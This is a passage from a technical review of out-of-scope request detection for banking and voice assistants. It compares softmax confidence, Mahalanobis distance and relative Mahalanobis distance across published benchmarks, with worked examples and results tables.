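The table gives the results for RoBERTa, generally the best of the five networks, with five training examples per intent. The last column, which the paper doesn't report, is estimated from the other figures and the sizes of the test sets. On Banking, for instance, RoBERTa correctly rejected 78.4% of the 350 near requests, or about 274. Those were 78.6% of all its rejections, so it must also have rejected about 75 of the 500 supported requests.

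| Test | Out-of-scope requests | In-scope accuracy | Recall | Precision | Supported requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | near | 83.8% | 78.4% | 78.6% | 15% |
| Banking | far | 83.8% | 97.0% | 92.9% | 15% |
| Credit cards | near | 64.5% | 86.8% | 63.3% | 35% |
| Credit cards | far | 81.2% | 96.7% | 91.4% | 18% |
| BANKING77 | near | 43.0% | 83.1% | 46.3% | 52% |
| BANKING77 | far | 62.1% | 93.9% | 68.7% | 21% |

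The Banking rows allow the cleanest comparison because in-scope accuracy and the share of supported requests rejected are identical in both, so the two thresholds were probably the same. At that threshold, RoBERTa missed about 22% of near requests and 3% of far ones. The gap in precision is less informative because the test has almost three times as many far requests as near ones. With 1,000 near requests and the same error rates, precision would have been about 91% instead of 78.6%, almost as high as for far requests.

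On BANKING77, RoBERTa's recall on near requests is 83.1%, higher than on Banking. This doesn't show that RoBERTa detects near requests better among 50 intents than among ten, because it rejects about 63% of all test requests, including 52% of those the assistant supports. Another 5% of supported requests get the wrong intent, leaving 43% with the right one.

BERT is a more extreme case, with the highest recall of the five networks on near requests in BANKING77 (90.9%) but only 25.4% of supported requests handled correctly. An assistant that rejected every request would have a recall of 100% and an in-scope accuracy of 0%, which add up to 100. On this test, the sum is 126 for RoBERTa, 116 for BERT and 110 for ALBERT, so BERT and ALBERT are only slightly better than that baseline.

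Larson and colleagues assume that needless fallbacks are fairly uncommon when they argue for favouring recall over precision, so their argument can't justify an assistant that rejects about half of supported requests. If 100 near out-of-scope requests arrived with every 1,000 supported ones, RoBERTa on BANKING77 would correctly reject 83 of the out-of-scope requests and wrongly reject about 520 of the supported ones.

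Recall alone can make near requests look easier to detect than far ones. With five examples per intent on Banking, ELECTRA caught 89.4% of near requests and 87.3% of far ones, and ALBERT caught 86.3% and 85.3%. But in both cases, the threshold for near requests was stricter and in-scope accuracy was around ten points lower. The sum of in-scope accuracy and recall, which takes this difference into account, is 8 to 33 points higher for far requests in all 30 comparisons (five networks, three tests and two amounts of training data).

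Doubling the number of training examples helped least on Banking, where Zhang and colleagues had chosen the held-out intents for their similarity. RoBERTa's sum of in-scope accuracy and recall for near requests rose only from 162 to 163, because recall gained eight points while in-scope accuracy lost seven. The sum rose from 151 to 165 on credit cards and from 126 to 139 on BANKING77, though RoBERTa still handled only 59.7% of supported BANKING77 requests correctly. ToD-BERT, which had additional pre-training on dialogues, did worse than RoBERTa on near requests in all three tests with both amounts of training data.

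BANKING77 is the hardest test even though its held-out intents were chosen at random, probably because five examples per intent are too few to distinguish 50 similar banking intents. The classifier then divides a supported request's probability among several intents, leaving it with as little confidence as an unsupported one. The number of intents doesn't explain the difficulty by itself. In the worked example, having 50 intents instead of ten would lower the in-scope request's probability from 0.978 to 0.892 and the near request's from 0.943 to 0.752, which widens the gap between them.

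Prompted language models show a similar pattern. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024), in-scope accuracy and the AUROC for detecting out-of-scope requests fell as the list of intents grew, and AUROC fell more.

### Confidence after more training

Zhang and colleagues also compared the confidence scores on the Banking development set. After 5-shot training, near requests scored higher than far requests, and their scores were close to those of in-scope requests or overlapped with them. RoBERTa's confidence in near requests was higher still after it trained on all 50 examples per intent.

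This is the expected result if training mainly strengthens the features the classifier already uses. Suppose more training doubles every logit in the worked example. The near request's probability rises from 0.943 to 0.9996, and the in-scope request's from 0.978 to 0.9999. The order hasn't changed, so a very precise threshold could still separate the two, but a threshold of 0.95 that used to catch the near request now misses it. Higher confidence in near requests therefore doesn't prove that the classifier separates them from in-scope requests less well, but it does mean that a developer can't keep an old threshold after retraining on more data.

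When the classifier missed requests from a held-out intent, it tended to assign them to one or a few of the ten supported intents. For example, it mistook questions about a bill's due date for questions about its amount. Zhang and colleagues expected this because of how they chose the held-out intents.

They also tried two newer methods based on contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar texts close together and different ones further apart. Neither showed promising improvement on near or far requests. Other researchers have instead trained an explicit boundary around each supported intent.

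### Masking the shared keywords

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the confusion came from shared words. For each of the most confused pairs of intents, they counted the words that appeared in both, leaving out very common ones such as "the". The due-date and bill-amount intents shared "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due". They then replaced the five most frequent shared words in the development requests with RoBERTa's mask symbol and classified the requests again.

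Most of the confused pairs were still confused after masking. With blanks for the masked words, one request about a due date became "i ___ to ___ what day i ___ to ___ my water ___". RoBERTa still assigned it to the bill-amount intent with a confidence of 0.84. Among the credit card requests, one about improving a credit score became "i'd ___ to make my ___ ___ better", and RoBERTa assigned it to changing a credit limit with a confidence of 0.86.

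The result shows that a near request can get high confidence without the most frequent shared words, but the classifier may still rely substantially on keywords.

The masked request still contains "water". Of the ten supported intents, only those about bills are likely to involve water, so the classifier may now rely on this word as it did on "bill" before. Zhang and colleagues chose which words to mask by how often they appeared in requests for both intents, not by how much the classifier relied on them. They masked the five most frequent shared words, rather than ten or fifteen, because masking five already removed much of each request.

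RoBERTa can also partly undo the masking. In pre-training, it learned to guess masked words from the words around them, and the gaps in "what day i ___ to ___ my water ___" are easy to fill. The embedding that the classifier receives may therefore represent a water bill almost as clearly as if the word "bill" were still there.

Finally, the classifier never saw a mask during fine-tuning, yet five of the 13 words in the water-bill request are masks. Its confidence in such an input may reflect how it treats unfamiliar text more than why it misclassifies ordinary near requests. This may have happened with the credit-score request. Zhang and colleagues were testing the words that request shares with the intent for asking what the score is, but the classifier assigned the masked version to a third intent, changing a credit limit. A useful control would be to mask the same number of words at random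 and compare the changes in confidence.

Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, give better evidence that keywords matter, because they changed the classifier's training and measured the effect on unmasked text. They argue that fine-tuned classifiers rely too heavily on a few words. For example, a classifier that has learned the topic "Apple" from news about the company might assign "I ate an apple this morning" to that topic. Their method adds two tasks to fine-tuning. The first trains the network to reconstruct masked keywords from the rest of the text. The second masks much of the context but keeps the keywords, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes.

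They tested this on product reviews from 50 Amazon categories, with a quarter of the categories known and the rest held out. The two tasks together raised BERT's AUROC from 80.6% to 85.5%. The tasks gave 80.5% and 81.5% when each was used alone with random words instead of keywords, so most of the gain depended on choosing words that influence the classifier. Reliance on keywords seems to cause some of the errors on held-out classes. But the corrected classifier still made many errors, and reviews from different product categories are longer and probably easier to tell apart than requests about a due date and a bill amount.

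Replacing a keyword with another ordinary word avoids unnatural input. Ouyang and colleagues do this automatically to make out-of-scope training examples. Their method finds the words most typical of an intent and replaces one of them with a word that fits the sentence but not the supported intents. For example, "How much did I spend this week" becomes "How much did I drink this week". Some replacements do not change the intent, and the method gives less weight to examples that appear to harm training.

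Training on these sentences raised the AUROC of softmax confidence on CLINC150 from 0.955 to 0.972, slightly above the 0.967 that the energy score reached without such training. Training on Wikipedia sentences lowered the energy score's AUROC from 0.967 to 0.961. This suggests that a classifier benefits from examples that share most of their words with a supported request but have a different intent. Such sentences could also test whether a classifier relies on keywords. If its confidence stays high after "spend" is changed to "drink", it is ignoring the word that determines the intent.

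### Later tests on the same intents

A later test in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* seems to contradict the finding that near requests are harder. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* uses CLINC150's banking and credit-card domains and BANKING77, along with other datasets, but adds examples of the unsupported intents to the training data. A classifier that treated "out of scope" as an extra class caught 92.8% of near requests and only 32.7% of far ones. These are averages over all the datasets that contain the relevant kind of request, so they don't show the result of each banking test.

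The near test requests belong to the same intents as the near training examples. The classifier had in effect learned those intents under the label "out of scope", but it hadn't learned to apply that label to unrelated questions. The result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding because their classifiers were trained without out-of-scope examples. It shows, however, that near requests aren't always harder. A developer who collects examples of the most common unsupported banking requests can expect to catch those requests, but may miss questions about other subjects.

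As a compromise, the same paper proposes reducing the classifier's confidence according to how far the request is from the closest training example, and reducing it further if that example is out of scope. This method caught 80.8% of near requests and 71.4% of far ones.

Sali and Toraman (2025) provide a closer replication in *Navigating the Unknown*. They held out half of BANKING77's intents and trained a small classifier on top of a compact variant of RoBERTa, whose weights they left unchanged. They used all the training data for the supported intents, about 130 examples each, and rejected any request with a confidence below 0.9. The classifier caught only 42.5% of near requests, while its in-scope F1 was 92.7%.

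RoBERTa had the opposite problem in Zhang and colleagues' 5-shot test, with 83.1% recall but 43.0% in-scope accuracy. The difference probably comes from both the threshold and the amount of training data. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the threshold is changed at the expense of in-scope accuracy whenever recall rises by more than accuracy falls, whereas a fixed threshold isn't adjusted for either.

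Sali and Toraman also applied the 0.9 threshold to data from real banking, insurance and telecommunications assistants, with only about five to ten training examples per intent. Recall was between 82% and 86%, but in-scope F1 was only 66% to 75%. These results suggest that a classifier with little training data assigns low confidence to nearly all requests and rejects too many supported ones, while one with plenty assigns high confidence to nearly everything in its subject area, including requests it doesn't support. When GPT-4o checked the classifier's choice on BANKING77, recall rose from 42.5% to between 62.7% and 84.0%, depending on the prompt.

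## Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned transformers

Mahalanobis distance bypasses the logits and compares a request's embedding with those of the training examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as a score for image classifiers. Write ψ(x) for the embedding of request x and μ_c for the centre of intent c, which is the average embedding of its training examples. Σ is a covariance matrix that all the intents share. The score is

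d(x) = min_c (ψ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ψ(x) − μ_c).

Strictly, this is the squared distance, but squaring doesn't change the order of the requests. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix scales each direction by how much embeddings of the same intent vary along it. A developer computes the score as follows:

1. Fine-tune the classifier on the labelled in-scope examples.
2. Run every training example through the network and store its embedding.
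3. Average the embeddings of each intent to get its centre.
4. Subtract from every embedding the centre of its own intent, and compute one covariance matrix from all these differences together.
5. Invert the matrix.
6. For a new request, compute the distance to every centre, keep the smallest, and reject the request if this is at or above the threshold.

In this invented example, embeddings have only two dimensions. The lost-card centre is at (8, 0) and the balance centre is at (0, 8). Within each intent, the variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The score is the squared horizontal difference divided by 4, plus the squared vertical difference. All four requests in the table are closest to the lost-card centre.

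| Request | Embedding | Straight-line distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost card, ordinary wording | (10, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Lost card, unusual wording | (12, 0) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| "Freeze my card until Monday" | (9, −1) | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" | (8, 4) | 4.0 | 16.0 |

The weather question and the unusually worded request are the same straight-line distance from the centre. Their scores differ because a difference of 4 is two standard deviations horizontally but four vertically. If the clusters follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 6 catches the weather question and wrongly rejects about 5% of lost-card requests. The freeze request lies inside the cluster, closer to the centre than either supported request. A threshold low enough to catch it would reject about 54% of lost-card requests.

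Sharing one covariance matrix across classes is practical because, with 768-dimensional embeddings, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a hundred examples of one intent. Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same Σ, the logarithm of each class's density contains the term −½ ψ(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ψ(x). This term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the class probabilities, leaving the form of a softmax classifier. Mahalanobis distance keeps the term, which contains information about how far the embedding is from all the supported intents. The argument doesn't prove that the embeddings are Gaussian, because other distributions can also produce a softmax classifier.

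In one of their tests, the classifier was trained to recognize ten kinds of object, and the unfamiliar images were photos of house numbers. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence detected 32% of the unfamiliar ones and Mahalanobis distance detected 55%. Combining several layers of the network and slightly altering each image before scoring it raised the Mahalanobis result to 96%. The alteration step doesn't carry over directly to text, because words can't be slightly altered in the same way.

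### Three datasets and several encoders

Podolskiy and colleagues applied the plain version to intents in 2021. Besides CLINC150, they used two datasets called ROSTD and SNIPS.

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, created ROSTD by adding 4,590 out-of-scope sentences to an existing dataset of about 43,000 requests, whose 12 intents include setting an alarm, cancelling one and asking for the weather. The people who wrote the new sentences saw examples of every intent so that they could avoid them. Two other people then checked each sentence, and a third settled any disagreement. About a third of the new sentences are vague queries, such as "On what website can I order medication?", and 28% ask for an opinion, for example on what colour goes with navy blue. Another 21% ask for actions such as making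 coffee or sending money. Most of the new sentences have little to do with alarms or the weather, so ROSTD mainly tests requests that are far from the supported ones.

SNIPS contains over 16,000 crowdsourced requests. *Snips Voice Platform* (2018) lists its seven intents: playing music, adding to a playlist, checking the weather, booking a restaurant, rating a book, finding a creative work and looking up film screenings. The dataset has no out-of-scope requests, so Podolskiy and colleagues held out randomly chosen intents to serve as out-of-scope requests, keeping about 75% of the data in scope.

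They compared older and newer encoders. The simplest was a bag of words, which counts words and ignores their order. An LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN) both read fixed word vectors. The newest encoders were BERT and RoBERTa, which are transformers. The networks were trained or fine-tuned on in-scope requests only. The table gives AUROC on a scale where chance is 50.

| Encoder and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
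|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, softmax | 91.5 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| CNN, softmax | 94.1 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| CNN, Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 98.1 | 87.1 |
| RoBERTa, softmax | 97.1 | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 99.8 | 97.6 |

On CLINC150, replacing softmax with Mahalanobis distance raises RoBERTa's AUROC from 97.1 to 98.4. With a threshold that accepts 95% of in-scope requests, RoBERTa then misses about 73 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests instead of about 125. Changing the encoder has a larger effect on AUROC than changing the score, since replacing the bag of words with RoBERTa adds 5.6 points. With the CNN on SNIPS, Mahalanobis distance does worse than softmax, and its AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

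RoBERTa also did better than BERT, perhaps because it was pre-trained on more varied text. Distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, kept their accuracy with Mahalanobis distance but lost some with softmax. This makes Mahalanobis distance useful for an assistant that has to run on a phone or a speaker.

### Clusters at right angles

Podolskiy and colleagues attribute these results to how fine-tuning shapes the embedding space. On CLINC150, fine-tuned RoBERTa in effect gives each of the 150 intents its own direction. The cosine similarity between a request's embedding and its intent's centre averages 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The similarity between two intents' centres averages 0, a right angle, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The centres are also almost equally far from the origin. The CNN's centres are closer together, with an average similarity of 0.35,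 or about 70 degrees.

This is close to neural collapse, the tendency that theory predicts for long training. According to *MahaVar* (2026), the embeddings of each class shrink towards their centre. The centres become equally distant from their common average and, measured from that average, spread as far apart in angle as possible. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), later theoretical work confirmed that this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss under mild conditions.

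When C class centres are spread as far apart as possible, the cosine similarity between any two is −1/(C − 1). That is −0.007 for CLINC150's 150 intents, −0.09 for ROSTD's 12 and −0.25 for five intents from SNIPS. Podolskiy and colleagues measured 0, −0.05 and −0.16, respectively. The comparison is loose because they apparently didn't subtract the common average first, but their values also become more negative as the number of classes falls.

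The centres of 150 intents can span at most 150 of an embedding's 768 dimensions. In-scope requests stay close to their centres, so their embeddings hardly vary in the other 600 or so dimensions. The covariance matrix therefore has very small variances in some directions, and dividing by them makes small deviations there count heavily. A deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the score in a direction with a variance of 1, and 100 in a direction with a variance of 0.0001.

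To check this, Podolskiy and colleagues split each test request's distance into contributions from separate directions, sorted from the largest variance to the smallest. With fine-tuned RoBERTa, out-of-scope requests stood out in the directions after the 150th. They didn't find this pattern in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or in the CNN. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) had earlier found, in an experiment on images, that low-variance directions contribute little to classification. A classifier that used only the nine directions with the most variance was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 20.5% for one that used the other 503. Yet unfamiliar images stood out in those 503 directions too.

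Podolskiy and colleagues also tried measuring the distance to a single centre for all in-scope requests, ignoring their intents. This score did about as well as the original, while plain Euclidean distance did far worse. The original score may therefore mostly measure whether a request falls outside the overall region of in-scope embeddings. If so, a bank's assistant would probably detect a question about the weather but could miss an unsupported request to freeze a card, which may fall well inside that region. A later variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts an overall distance of this kind from the distance to the closest intent.

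### How a sibling intent ends up in a known cluster

The largest errors on CLINC150 came from wrong labels, but in others the detector accepted unsupported requests that resemble a supported intent. For example, it accepted "read my friend's text message" as a request to send a text message, and it matched a question about an actress's age with the intent for asking the assistant's age.

As with the request to freeze a card, nothing in fine-tuning prevents this, because the training examples include no requests to read a message. The position of such a request depends on the features the network learned from other requests.

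To form a tight cluster, the network has to ignore differences between requests to send a text, such as the recipient, the message and the choice between "send", "shoot" and "write". It may be able to separate that cluster from the other 149 using little more than the fact that the request is about a text message. The request to read a text message is also about one, and it differs from the supported requests mainly in the verb, which the network has learned to ignore. If the assistant also supported reading messages, the network would have to distinguish the verbs to reduce its loss.

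In extreme cases, fine-tuned networks can suffer from feature collapse, mapping clearly different inputs to nearly the same place in the embedding space. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that an ordinary network can place two inputs anywhere in that space, however far apart the inputs were. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives feature collapse as a reason distance scores can fail.

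One remedy is to set a lower limit on how far the network can shrink a distance. For an embedding h, this limit has the form

‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≥ L₁ · d(x₁, x₂), with L₁ > 0,

where d measures how different the two inputs are. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) combines it with a matching upper limit. On CLINC150, a BERT trained with a method of this kind, called SNGP, had an AUROC of 96.9, slightly below the 97.3 of an ordinary BERT with Mahalanobis distance. The limit can only preserve differences that were there at the start. Reading a text and sending a text differ by one word, so by most measures d is small and the two embeddings may stay close.

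Making the clusters tighter may not help either. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that out-of-distribution detection got worse when an extra training loss pulled each class towards its centre. Podolskiy and colleagues warn that overfitting could spoil the geometry their score depends on. They say the greatest challenge is similar requests of which only some are in scope, for example when an assistant supports only one of two related actions.

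SNIPS contains such a pair. "Check the showtimes for Wonder Woman in Paris" asks about film screenings, and "Find me the I, Robot television show" asks for a creative work. Suppose the assistant supports only the first intent. Its other supported intents, such as music, restaurants and the weather, seldom involve films, so the network can identify a screening request by the film's title without learning what a showtime is. It may then place a request to find a film in the same cluster. *IDALC* (2025) reports a related error on SNIPS, where a classifier labeled "i m wondering when i can see hurry sundown" as a search for a creative work.

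Podolskiy and colleagues found that results fell sharply when one of two related intents was supported and the other was held out, though they don't report figures for individual splits. The overall spread gives some idea of the size of the effect. With 95% of in-scope requests accepted, RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance missed 11.2% of out-of-scope requests on average, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. If a researcher holds out two of the seven intents at random, the film intents are separated in 10 of the 21 possible splits. The average AUROC of 97.6 therefore mixes easy splits with hard ones, and an assistant that supports only one of two related actions will probably do worse.

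### Embeddings before and after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning can pull unsupported requests into known clusters, a developer might prefer embeddings from a model that has only been pre-trained. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested this approach with RoBERTa. They computed the centres and the covariance matrix from the labelled in-scope texts but left the network's weights unchanged. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies for ten passes through the training data.

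The table gives AUROC for three of their tests. In the first, the in-scope texts are posts from 20 Newsgroups and the out-of-scope texts are from RTE, a collection of sentences from news and Wikipedia. The second uses two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, which have the same labels but differ in style. The third divides the categories of one collection of news articles into known and unknown.

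| Test | Mahalanobis, pre-trained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour, pre-trained | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another kind of text | 100.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| Another style of film review | 99.6 | 89.3 | 96.7 | 86.5 |
| New categories of news | 55.0 | 88.7 | 81.6 | 92.4 |

Without fine-tuning, the network detected a change of domain almost perfectly. With Mahalanobis distance, it scored 100.0 on six of the seven datasets that Uppaal and colleagues compared with 20 Newsgroups, and 99.0 on the seventh. One of the six consisted of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, which were easy to detect because a one-line request to an assistant looks nothing like a forum post. This result doesn't show that the same embeddings would separate a question about the weather from one about a bank balance when customers type both into the same chat window.

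Before fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance at detecting new categories within a domain, because the embeddings of different categories overlapped almost completely. The centres of two news categories were only about 3 degrees apart on average, while an article was about 9 degrees from its own category's centre. After one pass of fine-tuning, the centres were nearly 90 degrees apart and the articles were between 30 and 40 degrees from their own category's centre. Between the first and tenth passes, the AUROC rose from 82.9 to 88.7 for new categories but fell from 96.1 to 94.5 for RTE.

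Podolskiy and colleagues found fine-tuning essential on CLINC150, which seems to conflict with the first two rows of the table. But CLINC150's in-scope and out-of-scope requests share the same style, as the news categories do.

Uppaal and colleagues deliberately put similar news categories, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", on the same side of the split, so their result also doesn't show that fine-tuning separates sibling intents. Fine-tuning can help detect most new categories and still pull the most similar ones into a known cluster.

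Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to recover information that fine-tuning discards. A transformer computes a vector for every word or piece of a word in each layer, and most detectors use a single vector from the last layer. Chen and colleagues averaged all the vectors. With SST-2 as the in-scope data and IMDB as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 69.9 to 97.6. On CLINC150, where the unfamiliar requests differ in intent, it rose only from 97.6 to 97.9. The earlier layers seem to contain a lot of information about style but little that identifies a new intent. Greater sensitivity to style could make an assistant reject slangy requests that it supports.

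The untouched network classifies too poorly to be used for everything. When Uppaal and colleagues trained only a new classification layer on top of it, accuracy on 20 Newsgroups was about 61% after 100 passes through the training data, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. A developer could instead keep both versions, using the untouched one to catch texts of another kind and the fine-tuned one for everything else.

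### Covariance from a handful of examples

A new assistant may have only five examples of each intent. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) of Amazon studied this case in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*.

In one experiment, RoBERTa was fine-tuned on five examples of each of ROSTD's 12 intents. With a covariance matrix computed from the same 60 examples, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 85.0. Computing the matrix from all of the roughly 30,000 training requests, without further fine-tuning, raised AUROC to 98.9. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-scope requests, the share of out-of-scope requests missed fell from 75% to 5%. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 requests. Five examples per intent were therefore enough to produce useful embeddings, but too few to estimate the covariance matrix well.

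Sixty points can vary in at most 59 directions, but the embedding has 768 dimensions. The estimated variance in the remaining directions is zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives those directions no weight. If Podolskiy and colleagues are right, out-of-scope requests stand out mostly in directions where in-scope requests hardly vary, and the pseudoinverse discards many of those directions.

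Shrinkage avoids the problem by mixing the estimated matrix with a simple one. For an embedding with d dimensions,

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr(Σ)/d) I,

where tr(Σ)/d is the average variance over all directions and I is the identity matrix. Talur and colleagues set α to 0.1. A direction with an estimated variance of zero then gets a tenth of the average variance, so a deviation in that direction adds to the score again. The table shows AUROC with five examples per intent.

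| Dataset | Examples in total | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis with shrinkage | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 92.1 | 93.9 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.1 | 95.0 |

Without shrinkage, Mahalanobis distance does much worse than softmax on the three datasets with the fewest examples. On ROSTD with 12 intents, shrinkage closes about two thirds of the gap between the 60-example matrix and the 30,000-example one. Keeping only the variances works almost as well, with an AUROC of 93.9. The corrected score beats energy on three of the four datasets, but by 1.5 points or less. Results on those three varied by about three points or more between random samples of training examples, so there's no strong reason to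 prefer either score with so little data.

### More intents, shorter distances

Talur and colleagues also trained models on different numbers of CLINC150's intents, with ten examples of each. With 20 intents instead of 3, out-of-scope requests were 20% closer to the nearest centre. With all 150 intents, the average distance between in-scope and out-of-scope requests was 37% smaller. Detection became less accurate as the number of intents grew.

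Part of this follows from how the score is defined. It is the distance to the nearest centre, so if the embeddings stay fixed, adding a centre can reduce it but never increase it. The meaning of the requests also matters, because a longer list of intents is more likely to include one close to any given request. Xu and colleagues attributed the fall in out-of-scope F1 in their held-out-intent tests to the crowding of supported intents, and these distances give that explanation some support.

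Extra intents can also help if they make the network learn a distinction it would otherwise ignore. For example, an assistant that supports both film intents from SNIPS can't tell them apart by the title alone. On CLINC150, this benefit was evidently too small to make up for the crowding. A developer who expands an assistant from 20 intents to 150 should therefore choose the threshold again, because the old one will probably accept more out-of-scope requests.

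Lee and colleagues show that a developer can add a class without retraining the network, by computing the class's centre and updating the covariance matrix. The bank's assistant could quickly start supporting temporary freezes this way. But if the network already places freeze requests among the lost-card examples, the new centre will almost coincide with the lost-card centre, and the assistant will keep confusing the two kinds of request until the developer fine-tunes the network on both.

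## Relative Mahalanobis distance on intents, images and genomes

Mahalanobis distance adds up an input's deviations from the nearest class centre over every direction of the embedding. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) argue that the score often fails on inputs close to the known classes because of this sum. They correct it by subtracting a second distance, and tested the correction on requests to an assistant, photographs and bacterial DNA, which allows a fairly direct comparison of text with images.

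### A small difference in a long sum

Suppose an embedding has 768 directions and in-scope embeddings follow a normal distribution around their intent's centre. After scaling, each direction adds 1 on average to an in-scope request's squared distance. The total averages 768, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39.

An out-of-scope request might differ from an in-scope one only by a shift of 3 standard deviations in one direction. The shift adds 9 to the sum, which is less than a quarter of the sum's own standard deviation. The AUROC would be about 56%, barely better than chance. A score that used only that direction, out of the 768, would reach about 97%.

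Ren and colleagues saw something similar in images. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, and tested it with unfamiliar photos from CIFAR-10, which has ten other classes. The unfamiliar photos were further from the class centres than the familiar ones in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, which contributed a large part of the total distance, both sets were about equally far away. Ren and colleagues conjecture that the first 120 directions represent what distinguishes the classes and the rest represent features that all the photos share.

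One remedy is to drop the low-variance directions. A score that kept only the 76 directions with the most variance had an AUROC of 79.7%, compared with 75.0% for a score that used all of them. But Ren and colleagues chose 76 by trying every possible cut-off on the unfamiliar photos, which a developer wouldn't have.

### Subtracting a background distance

The corrected score is called relative Mahalanobis distance. In the notation of the previous section, it is

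d_rel(x) = min_c (ψ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ψ(x) − μ_c) − (ψ(x) − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (ψ(x) − μ₀),

where μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of all the training embeddings, ignoring their labels. The developer computes one more mean and one more matrix, with no retraining and nothing to tune.

The subtraction works because Σ₀ equals Σ plus the covariance of the class centres. After the space is scaled by Σ, the centres of C intents differ along at most C − 1 directions. Along every other direction, the two distances contain the same term, so it cancels. For an assistant with 150 intents, at most 149 of the 768 directions affect the score.

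If the shift in the example lies along one of those 149 directions and the centres are far apart, the AUROC rises only from about 56% to about 64%, because the other 148 directions still add noise. With ten intents, only nine directions would remain, and the AUROC would be about 86%.

Ren and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and two classes that differ only in the first. The unfamiliar points were 8 standard deviations from the nearest class in that dimension. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83.1%, and the relative score had 100%. This is the best case for the correction, because the unfamiliar points differ from the known classes in the dimension that separates those classes from each other.

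Relative Mahalanobis distance may discard the difference between a near out-of-scope request and the supported ones. A bank's supported intents might differ mainly in subject, such as cards or balances, while an unsupported request to freeze a card differs from a supported lost-card report mainly in its verb. If the embedding represents that verb in a direction along which the supported intents don't differ, plain Mahalanobis distance includes the difference, even if only weakly, but the relative score removes it.

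The relative score can also be read as a likelihood ratio. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared distance plus a constant, so the relative score is −2 log(p_c(x)/p₀(x)) plus a constant. Here p_c is the Gaussian for the closest intent and p₀ is the Gaussian for all the training data. The score measures how much better the embedding fits the closest intent than the training data as a whole.

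Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, connect this ratio to the probability that an input belongs to a new class. In their model, the centres of unseen classes come from the same distribution as the known centres. They prove that the relative score closely tracks the log-odds of belonging to a known class if the classes are compact and far apart and have many examples. The assumption about new centres suits near requests quite well, because a bank's unsupported intents probably lie in the same general region as its supported ones.

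The correction can't move a request out of a cluster, though. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, catching the freeze request meant rejecting about 54% of lost-card requests. With the relative score and equal numbers of examples of the two intents, that share falls to 38%, which is still too high for a bank to accept.

### Results before and after fine-tuning

In the genome test, the network had to assign 250-letter DNA fragments to ten classes of bacteria, and the unfamiliar fragments came from 60 other classes. The table gives AUROC in percent. Softmax confidence isn't available for networks that have only been pre-trained, because they have no classifier for these classes.

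| Data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | BERT, pre-trained only | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
| CLINC150 | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pre-trained only | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
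| Genomes | Trained from scratch | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| Genomes | BERT-style model, pre-trained only | 48.5 | 60.4 | – |
| Genomes | BERT-style model, fine-tuned | 55.9 | 72.0 | 72.0 |

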